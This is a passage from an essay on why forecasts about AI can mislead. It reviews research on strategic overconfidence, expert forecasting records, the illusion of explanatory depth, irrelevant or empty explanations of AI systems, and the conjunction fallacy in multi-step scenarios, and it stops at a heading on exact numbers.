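Speakers may also exaggerate on purpose. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Their overconfidence helped them sell, and it grew when they had to compete with one another.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* quotes an account of a market in which buyers paid advisers to guess weights. Before paying, buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. Answers stopped becoming more precise when each buyer had only one adviser to accept or refuse.

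Competition can make even people who aim for accuracy overstate their confidence, if they want to beat their rivals. LeCompte summarizes a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler in which forecasters who compete on accuracy do best by stating extreme probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both think an event is 70% likely, and the one with the better Brier score on that single question wins a prize. If the first says 70%, the second can say 80% and win seven times in ten, though with a worse average score, like Price and Stone's overconfident adviser. The first then does better to say 90%, and so on until both claim to be certain.

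Public predictions may be overconfident because customers reward confidence. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) tested whether advisers would stop exaggerating if it lost them business. In his first experiment, 216 online workers predicted whether ten stocks would end up above or below a given price. Some worked privately. Others showed their confidence to a customer, who could pay to see the prediction, and earned a raffle ticket each time the customer paid.

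The customer was really a computer program designed to penalize overconfidence. After the first round, extra confidence didn't help advisers who had been right, and for those who had been wrong, each extra percentage point cut the odds of selling the next prediction by 5%. After nine rounds of this, the advisers were still more overconfident than the people who worked privately. Van Zant accepts that more rounds or clearer penalties might have reduced their overconfidence, but real advisers usually get slower and less regular feedback than his did.

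Further experiments suggest that the exaggeration was deliberate. Each participant stated their confidence once as an adviser and once in private, where they earned more for being honest. Those who profited when customers hired them claimed more confidence as advisers than in private, while those with nothing to gain did not. In a survey of 94 people who give advice for a living, 37% admitted conveying more confidence than they knew was justified on an occasion when their business or career depended on seeming expert, compared with 16% for an occasion when it didn't.

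Still, the audience had a rather small effect in the first experiment. Participants were 81% confident on average and right 53% of the time, a gap of 28 points. Advisers were about three points more confident than people who worked privately, so most of the overconfidence was there without a customer. Founders have far more at stake than a raffle ticket and may exaggerate more, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

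Buyers of forecasts may not want accuracy. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) that people often use predictions to side with an ideology or show authority. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, who found during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. When he warned his superiors, he learned that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

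### Founders and laboratory heads

A founder who promises a product in two years may win investors, staff and customers who would ignore one who says "somewhere between two and fifteen". The founder gets the money immediately, and any embarrassment comes years later, if people still remember the promise. Similarly, Buehler and colleagues suggest that promoters of large public projects may be deliberately optimistic because they need political approval. Being right also brings large rewards. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, note that managers and entrepreneurs who back a hit get promoted, grow rich and may appear on magazine covers.

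Founders can be overconfident even without a financial incentive. People who think a technology is forty years away seldom start companies to build it, so those who run AI laboratories will tend to be people who already expected success soon. Similarly, most people who write books about the failures of AI already thought poorly of it before they started writing.

None of this makes a founder's forecast false. If a laboratory head would predict success whatever the facts were, a listener can ignore the prediction, as with the used-car dealer. But the prediction is no reason to become more doubtful, because the speaker's motive isn't evidence about the machine. Founders often know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased system performs, so their forecasts may well be informative. A bold forecast can also help bring about what it predicts by attracting the money and engineers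 that the work needs. Van Zant likewise advises against ignoring advisers' confidence altogether, because it tends to correlate with accuracy even when they exaggerate it.

### Which experts become famous

Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 experts in politics, economics, journalism and related fields. They answered questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Gardner and Tetlock count about 28,000 predictions, while Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* gives 82,361, probably because she counts a separate probability for each possible answer. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

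Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while their politics and qualifications made little difference. Tetlock calls those who applied a single idea to many subjects hedgehogs, after an old Greek saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing. They were far more likely to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible", and they did worse than random guessing. The experts he calls foxes drew on many sources, changed their minds more easily and often said "maybe". They beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, though not by much. A hedgehog's big idea can be that a technology will change everything or that it is a fraud, and Tetlock mentions both "boomsters" and "doomsters".

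The media prefer hedgehogs. Tetlock asks people to imagine a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, and the other explains that there are forces on both sides and that things will probably stay as they are. In his data, the more famous experts were less accurate, and Begley reports that fame predicted lower accuracy more strongly than anything else Tetlock first looked at predicted accuracy. This doesn't tell us whether producers choose overconfident people, people grow overconfident once they are famous, or both. Social media may reward the same style. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence* describes an analysis of pundits in which confidence was nearly three times as powerful as accuracy in winning followers.

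The experts in Tetlock's study clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, though some people take the study to show that experts know nothing. Because its questions were mostly about politics and economics, the study is only indirect evidence about people who forecast technology.

Tetlock told WNYC Studios, in *The Guessing Game*, that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, even though foxes are more accurate on average. His example is Winston Churchill, who warned about Nazi Germany as early as 1933. Churchill was just as adamant that India should not govern itself, and once compared Gandhi to Hitler, but people mostly remember the warning about Germany.

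### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Denrell and Fang went further and argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School reports that, in the newspaper's data, the experts who became famous for correctly going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the longer term. Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single sign often do.

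Suppose, for illustration, that a boom occurs in 5 of every 100 quarters. Over 100 quarters, a careful forecaster predicts two booms and is right about one. An excitable forecaster predicts thirty and is right about three. The careful forecaster makes 5 mistakes, counting both false alarms and missed booms, while the excitable one makes 29. Yet if the two kinds of forecaster are equally common, three out of four people who have just called a boom correctly are excitable.

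Denrell gives the real example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. Sohn said he got the idea from a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters. But two bad periods are also too few to judge him by, and The Wall Street Journal later congratulated Sohn and four others on their forecasts for 2024.

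Selection can make someone look like a prophet even when nobody has any skill at prediction. If 100 people each predict a different breakthrough every year, and each prediction has a 10% chance of coming true, about ten people will be right in the first year. If their successes are independent, about one will be right two years running (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1). Journalists will quote that person rather than the other 99, because he or she has twice foreseen what hardly anyone else expected, even though the next prediction still has only a 10% chance of coming true.

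A listener who can't rule out skill should be somewhat more impressed. Suppose one of the 100 is a real expert whose predictions come true half the time. Someone who has been right two years in a row then has about a 20% chance of being that expert, up from 1%. After four correct years in a row, the chance is about 86%. A long enough run of successes is good evidence of skill, but two are too few when 100 people could have had them.

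Predictions about AI are rarely independent, because many people make the same one. If all 100 forecasters had predicted the same breakthrough each year, usually none would have been right both times, and about once in a hundred times all of them would have been. Even then, they would have made only two distinct correct predictions between them. One success can also help cause the next. Denrell remarks in Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that a firm that got lucky one year starts the next with an advantage.

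Sceptics can build an impressive record even more easily. Each of these breakthroughs has a 10% chance of happening, so if 100 people each pick one every year and say it certainly won't happen, about 81 of them will be right two years running. They need no more skill than the prophet did, and all 100 are overconfident because they treat a 10% chance as impossible.

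## Does feeling that we understand a technology mislead us?

Someone who knows how a technology works can check a claim about it against that knowledge, rather than judging it only by the person making it. A plumber can do this when a salesman promises that a new joint will never leak. But people often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Listeners with this illusion may believe they are checking a claim against knowledge when they are only comparing it with a guess.

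### Rate, explain, rate again

Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated the illusion in 2002 with a simple procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes:

1. People learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, saying how each step caused the next.
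4. They tried a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Ratings fell after people tried to explain. The average first rating was only about the middle of the scale, according to the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman, interviewed by Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*.

People can feel that they understand a zipper without being able to explain how it works. Most can say that the slider joins two rows of teeth, but fewer can say what inside the slider makes the teeth lock, why the teeth then hold when someone pulls the fabric sideways, or how the same slider separates them again. They may not notice these gaps until they have to write out an explanation.

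Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as national capitals, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that gaps in factual knowledge are easier to notice. People have no answer when asked for a capital they don't know, such as Chad's, but they can picture a zipper closing without knowing how it works.

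The finding for devices has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 participants. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They also found that power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion, so a chief executive may be only slightly more prone to it than anyone else.

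A lower second rating doesn't prove that the first was a mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may at first be answering an easier question than the one the researchers meant. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A person who rates their understanding of a can opener at 5 may be right if they mean that they know how to use one.

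Meyers and colleagues, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), found that explaining one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one. So the exercise seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general, as well as showing them a gap in one explanation.

Neither point makes the first ratings a good guide to how well people understand how things work. But the confusion between using a technology and understanding it matters for AI. Someone who writes letters with a chatbot every day learns which instructions work. That knowledge is useful, but it is little help in understanding how the software produces the letter, and less in predicting what its successor will be able to do in five years.

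### Does losing the illusion change people's opinions?

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They suspected that people hold strong opinions about complex policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. If so, trying to explain a policy should make people less sure that they understand it, and then less extreme in their views.

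In one experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained how two of the policies would work, their average rating fell modestly, from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the middle of a scale running from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor", so it could range from 0 to 3. Among people who gave their position both before and after writing an explanation, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. They might have toned down their second answer because they had just explained poorly and felt they ought to, so the researchers asked another group for their position only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, also lower than the first group's initial 1.41, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

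The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's opinion of it. Listing reasons didn't change how extreme people's opinions were, and it only slightly lowered their sense that they understood the policy, mainly among those who couldn't think of a reason. Fernbach and colleagues point out that reasons can come from values or hearsay. A person can say "a flat tax is fair" without knowing what it would do to government revenue.

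In the third experiment, people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Those who started with the strongest opinions were less likely to donate after explaining the policy than after listing reasons.

These results suggested a simple way to reduce extremism, but other researchers could not reproduce the change in opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, preregistered two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people (the original analysed 112), and a replication of the third, with 343 (the original analysed 92). None of the key effects was statistically significant. People reported less understanding after explaining the policies, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

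| What happened after people explained a policy | Fernbach and colleagues | Crawford and Ruscio |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Fell | Fell |
| Extremity of opinion | Fell | No clear change |

In a later and much larger study, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) ran three replications and extensions with 5,139 people in Hong Kong after political conflict there. People took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. The setting and the issues were more heated than in the original study, so this doesn't mean that explaining usually makes people more extreme, but it leaves little reason to expect explaining to make them more moderate.

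In Crawford and Ruscio's experiments, people again came to feel that they understood less than they had thought, but the further claim that people who notice their ignorance will moderate their views did not replicate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists both later papers simply as "failed", which can make it look as if the whole idea failed.

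Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. Someone who argues that AI will transform the economy, or that it is a bubble, may therefore become more confident without having learned anything.

### Borrowing understanding from experts

People may also feel they understand something because they think somebody else does. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) tested this with invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock. Participants read a brief description of each phenomenon, with no explanation, and were told either that scientists understood it or that scientists did not.

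Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports four experiments, with nearly 700 participants in all, on how well people feel they understand phenomena such as glowing rocks. In the first, people rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 on average when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they didn't. In the fourth, the researchers reminded people that a description is not an explanation, and the ratings were closer, at 2.10 and 1.90. All four averages are near the bottom of the scale, so participants generally felt they understood little even when scientists understood the phenomenon.

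The second experiment added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but couldn't share their knowledge because it was a government secret. Participants' ratings of their own understanding averaged 1.93 when the knowledge was open, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when scientists had none. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge raises our own sense of understanding only if we could in principle access it.

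The third experiment tested whether people were just rating how understandable the phenomenon was, or claiming to understand it to avoid looking slow. Telling people that it was easy or hard to understand made no difference to the effect, which counts against both explanations. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found the effect in China, where they thought a more collectivist culture might make a difference (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*).

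But these experiments compared only two situations, so they couldn't show whether experts' knowledge raises felt understanding or experts' ignorance lowers it. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports three experiments, with 1,080 people, that added a group who heard nothing about experts. Compared with this group, people who heard that experts understood did not feel they understood more, but people who heard that experts did not understand felt they understood less.

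If experts are baffled by a glowing rock, it seems sensible for a layperson who has read two lines about it to lower their rating of how well they understand it. If people make a mistake, it is in their initial rating, which is about the same when they hear nothing about experts as when they hear that someone has explained the rock.

### A technology that its builders can't fully explain

An engineer can say what every part of a zipper does and why the whole thing closes. The builders of the large language models behind today's chatbots know how they train a model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The builders can also inspect every weight, but they generally cannot explain which weights led to a given answer, and why, the way an engineer can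 explain a zipper.

In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) call it practically impossible to give a precise causal explanation of a model's particular output. The paper is an essay by two employees of an AI company, not an experiment, and "impossible" may be too strong. They accept that approximate explanations can be given after the fact.

If people respond to AI as they did to glowing rocks, those who haven't heard that its builders don't fully understand it will probably assume that someone does. Hearing otherwise should lower their sense that they understand AI themselves, though probably by only a fraction of a point. Company secrecy could have a similar effect, since secret knowledge did little to increase people's sense of understanding in Sloman and Rabb's second experiment. So people's sense that they understand AI may be easier to weaken than their sense that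 they understand a can opener, if someone tells them how much is unknown.

Easy access to answers could have the opposite effect. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know what they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one because they trust its source. A person can now ask a chatbot how chatbots work and get a clear, friendly paragraph in seconds. The essay offers an argument rather than data, so experiments are needed to test whether such answers improve people's understanding or only strengthen their feeling that they understand.

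In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system's own explanations help people see what it can't do. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and, without telling participants, gave the systems some of the pictures in black and white. Participants always saw the pictures in colour. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture and wrongly with the black-and-white one, so they knew that the missing colour caused the mistakes.

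Each of the 160 participants judged 32 answers. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the system's explanation of each one. Participants rated how well the system recognized colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to reveal the fault, so that people would lower their ratings of the system's colour recognition in particular.

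Instead, explanations generally made the systems seem more competent, whether or not they were working properly. One example suggests why. Asked what season a photograph showed, a system that couldn't detect colour answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". Such systems learn to write explanations from examples by people, who do see colour, and a participant looking at a summer photograph would expect to read about green trees. The explanation could therefore hide the fault it was supposed to reveal.

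Sieker and colleagues also describe earlier work by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which an AI system highlighted the words behind its answers. The highlighting made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

The picture study is limited as evidence about public opinion of AI. It measured how competent people thought the systems were, not how well people thought they understood them, so it is only indirect evidence about the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants also saw some systems that worked and some that didn't, which made it hard to learn the weakness of any one of them. The systems were research models, one of them built on a cut-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A modern chatbot might explain what it did more faithfully, but its wrong explanations could also be much more convincing.

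### From "I understand it" to "I believe it"

We would need separate evidence to conclude that people believe bold claims about AI because they think they understand the technology.

In theory the step makes sense. Take two people who would each give a 50% chance to the claim that AI will do most office work within ten years, if they had no idea how AI works. One has heard that AI systems learn from examples as children do, and thinks that, if this is the whole story, the claim is 90% likely. The other has heard that they only predict the next word, and thinks that, if *this* is the whole story, the claim is 10% likely. How far each should move from 50% depends on how likely they think it is that their explanation is good enough to settle the matter:

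| Chance that their own explanation is good enough | Enthusiast's belief in the claim | Sceptic's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 18% |
| 30% | 62% | 38% |

For the enthusiast in the first row, the calculation is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. The figures are invented, but overrating one's understanding makes beliefs more extreme in either direction. If both people tried to write out how an AI system does an accountant's job and found that they couldn't, their estimates should move closer together.

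Fernbach and colleagues expected roughly this to happen with policies, but the replications suggest that it mostly doesn't. Even in their own first experiment, people whose felt understanding fell further were less certain of their positions, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.31, so one accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

A defender of the step could reply that policies are a poor test. Someone can favour a single-payer health system because they think everyone deserves care, and still favour it after discovering that they can't explain how it would pay hospitals. When AI will do most office work is a question of fact, so not knowing the mechanism should matter more. This is partly right, but opinions about AI also rest on hopes for new medicines, dislike of large companies or fear for one's job, none of which depends on knowing how the technology works.

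The evidence is somewhat stronger for products. Fernbach and colleagues cite separate research in which consumers' sense of how well they understood a product affected how much they would pay for it. Paying for a product is closer to believing a vendor than supporting a flat tax is, but buyers may also pay more because they feel able to use the product.

Nor does it follow that people who discover their ignorance become easier to convince. Fernbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more likely to change their attitude to a policy when they had less confidence in their knowledge of it. But Humiston and Rand (2023), in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, report that exposing the illusion can make persuasion harder. Someone who has just failed to explain how a chatbot works may be readier to listen to an expert, or may decide to distrust everyone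 who sounds as if they know. If the expert's evidence is good, the second response leaves them worse off. (Whether asking for explanations can nevertheless help people to judge claims belongs with the other remedies.)

A false sense of understanding can lead people to dismiss a technology just as it can make them enthusiastic about it. Bertina and Shakeri describe a language model as fundamentally a next-token predictor with no explicit internal model of the world. Yet on the same page they say that nobody can precisely trace why a model produced a particular output. If so, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what is or isn't represented inside it. "It predicts the next token" correctly describes the task the builders trained the model on, but not the calculations the model came to use for that task or how much it can do with them. Bertina and Shakeri are writing about who should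 answer for a model's advice, and much of their argument could stand without the claim about internal models. But people often use the next-token description to declare that a machine could never do something, and it supports that conclusion no better than "it learns like a child" supports the opposite one.

People can have good grounds for believing a claim about a machine without knowing how it works. Doctors can learn from a trial that a drug works before anyone knows why, and a developer who can't explain a model's answers can still count how many are correct. A law firm that tries contract-reading software on fifty old contracts learns more about the supplier's claim than it would from a partner who can explain how language models are trained but hasn't tested the software.

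## How much do explanations, stories, numbers and repetition persuade?

A company selling contract-reading software may explain how the software works, tell a story about the law office of 2030, quote an accuracy of 93.7% and make the same promise at every meeting. Any of these could tell the buyer something useful, but they could also make the promise more convincing without adding evidence for it. To test for this second effect, psychologists add an irrelevant explanation, an extra detail, a more exact figure or a repetition to a claim and see whether people rate it more highly.

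Researchers have tested irrelevant explanations directly on AI systems. The evidence about stories and repetition, and most of the evidence about exact numbers, comes from other subjects, such as diplomacy and trivia, so applying it to AI is extrapolation.

### Irrelevant science

For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues described psychological findings to people, followed each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it (the "curse of knowledge"). The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse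 to circuitry in the frontal lobes. Even if that's true, it doesn't explain why people make the error.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. Novices, students and experts all rated good explanations higher than bad ones. The irrelevant brain science raised the ratings of bad explanations among the 81 novices and the 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not among the 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the brain science was included.

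The effect is modest but has replicated. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the test with bad explanations five times. They combined their data with the original study's and estimated that brain science added 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than a random person who didn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

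Even 0.25 may be too high, because Bennett and McLaughlin found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect also varied so much between studies that they would expect some new ones to find no effect, or a small one in the opposite direction. It was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors, so technical explanations may please people more than they persuade them.

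In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations mostly among those with less expertise. But when they gave the curse-of-knowledge example to 887 biology and biochemistry students over fifteen years, the students preferred the good explanation without the brain science, rating it 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.28 with it. The students saw only one example, and the results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became clear only after about 400 students.

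The appeal of neuroscience may be one case of a wider preference for explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, with 259 people and six fields, from physics to social science. For example, some participants read why male anole lizards bob their heads at other males, along with an unneeded remark about testosterone. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated explanations with such additions 1.26 on average and those without 1.04. When each field was analysed separately, the difference was statistically clear only for psychology, and in social science the explanations without additions scored higher. The quality of the explanation mattered far more, with good ones averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53.

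Length could explain some of these results, because people also find longer explanations more satisfying, as Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) report in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. It can't explain the lizard result, because Hopkins and colleagues kept their explanations to nearly the same length. A better objection is that the remark about testosterone might improve the explanation a little. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) acknowledge this criticism in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, although experts had judged that the additions explained nothing. The researchers instead asked 82 people which research methods would suit various questions. People mostly chose methods from the question's own field or the next more basic one, with some extra preference for neuroscience. That is a fairly sensible way to think about science,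 and it may be why people accept an irrelevant remark from the right field.

People can make the same mistake with claims about AI. A buyer who hears "Our software finds risky clauses because its neural network has 200 billion parameters" learns what the software is made of, but not how many risky clauses it misses. The claim "It can't understand a contract because it only multiplies matrices" leaves out the same information. Mathematics may also impress people. Weisberg and colleagues mention an experiment by Eriksson in which bogus mathematical terms raised people's ratings of research summaries.

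### Pictures of brains

Brain images once seemed even more persuasive than written explanations of brain science. McCabe and Castel (2008) had people read a news article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw it with a picture of a brain agreed with its conclusion 0.26 points more on a four-point scale. Other researchers eagerly took up the finding, and one wrote in a medical journal that brain images "can be extremely misleading".

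Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it, so they ran ten experiments with the same article and 1,971 people. When they combined these with the original data, the picture's effect shrank to 0.07 points, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also reviewed the evidence and found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually influential. Researchers who repeated this idea had relied too heavily on a striking result that nobody had yet replicated.

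Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons why the picture did so little. The article already discussed brain scans, so the words may have done any persuading there was to do. And a picture of active frontal lobes doesn't help a reader who has no idea what the frontal lobes do. By the same reasoning, a stock image of a glowing circuit board probably adds little to an article about AI. (A demonstration of a product at work is different, because it provides some actual evidence.)

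### Explanations of AI systems

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether irrelevant information could make people trust an AI system that didn't deserve it. The researchers deliberately built an unfair system to predict who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass, ignoring grades and test scores.

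Each of 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the system's prediction for each. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about who had made the system. A second group also saw statistics on its accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of similar past candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it showed how the system made its predictions.

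The third group agreed with the system 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than the first group did. No participant worked out exactly how it decided. The charts showed grades and test scores, which may have misled people into assuming that the system used them.

This study is small, with fewer than 30 people in each group, and the groups' ratings did not clearly differ on three of its four questions about fairness. But it is closer to an AI buyer's situation than the brain studies are, because people had to decide whether to go along with a system's answers, and extra detail made them go along more often.

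An explanation can also satisfy people while teaching them nothing. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best ages for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US public pension. After each practice problem, an AI assistant gave a third of them a useful explanation and another third an explanation with no new information, while the rest got none. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study tested how people respond to a machine's explanations rather than how well machines explain.

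In the test that followed, people who had received useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than those who had received empty ones or none. Empty explanations led to no better results than none, yet people found them as satisfying as the useful ones. The same team found this in an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. There, an empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and a useful one was that the move attacked two pieces at once.

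Other studies have had conflicting results on whether empty explanations make people trust a machine. Shymanski and colleagues cite one study in which empty explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones did, and another, by Bingjie Liu, in which they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In the picture-question study by Sieker and colleagues, explanations made faulty systems seem more competent. Together, these studies suggest that people are poor at judging how good an AI system is from its explanations. None of the experiments tested whether technical detail makes people believe a company's promises or a forecast about AI in 2035.

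### Detailed stories

Adding an event to a story can make it more convincing, even though it can't make it more likely. "The software makes a mistake and the firm loses a client" can't be more probable than "the software makes a mistake", because the longer version also requires the mistake to happen. People who judge the longer version more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

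In one of their tests, they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts from companies, universities and research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

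The invasion seems to have made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge such stories partly by how well the events fit together, and extra events can improve the fit. The students in the planning studies did something similar when they imagined finishing a thesis step by step.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Someone who hadn't thought about Poland could reasonably raise his estimate after learning of a way the suspension might happen. But he should then raise his estimate for the suspension by itself as well, and the forecasters who saw only the suspension apparently hadn't thought of enough ways it could happen. So the fallacy arises partly because people fail to imagine causes until a story supplies them.

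How often people commit the fallacy depends on how the question is asked. In another Tversky and Kahneman problem, people estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating numbers out of 100 men. Ralph Hertwig, a critic of the original research, argued that counting removes the error and that some people misread the word "and". He and Kahneman tested this together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Counting alone did not remove the error. The error disappeared when they used Hertwig's clearer wording and left out some unrelated questions, but the two still disagreed about what that meant.

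Scenarios about AI tend to consist of many steps. Consider one in which each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| A laboratory builds a system that can do most of an accountant's tasks | 80% |
| It becomes cheap enough for ordinary firms | 64% |
| Regulators let firms use it for official accounts | 51% |
| Most large firms adopt it | 41% |
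| They halve their accounting staff by 2035 | 33% |

Each step looks likely, but the whole scenario has only a 33% chance of happening. The steps don't need to be independent for this to hold, because each 80% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. The same applies to a story of failure in which a system makes a costly error, insurers refuse to cover it, regulators ban it, investors leave and development stops. If each step is 80% likely given the earlier ones, that story also has a 33% chance.

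People who write scenarios can reply that they never said this exact path was likely. A scenario can still be useful, because it shows how one event might lead to another and gives critics specific steps to dispute. This is a good reply if readers don't conclude that the path is probable, but the experiment in Istanbul suggests that some will, even among professionals.

The 33% is the chance that all five steps in the scenario happen, but the same ending could come about in other ways. Large firms might halve their accounting staff without following the scenario, perhaps by using several cheaper tools instead of one powerful system. If there is a 25% chance of this when the scenario fails, the total chance of the ending is about 50% (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25). A reader who says "five things have to go right, so it probably won't happen" has overlooked these other ways.

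Multiplying the chances of separate steps can produce overconfident denials in another way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method had a weakness. A candidate who gets through four stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fifth should go up. Silver later wrote that he had acted like a pundit. Anyone who lists ten obstacles to an AI forecast coming true and multiplies the chances of overcoming each can make the same mistake, because a technology that has overcome seven of them is more likely to overcome the eighth.

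### Exact numbers

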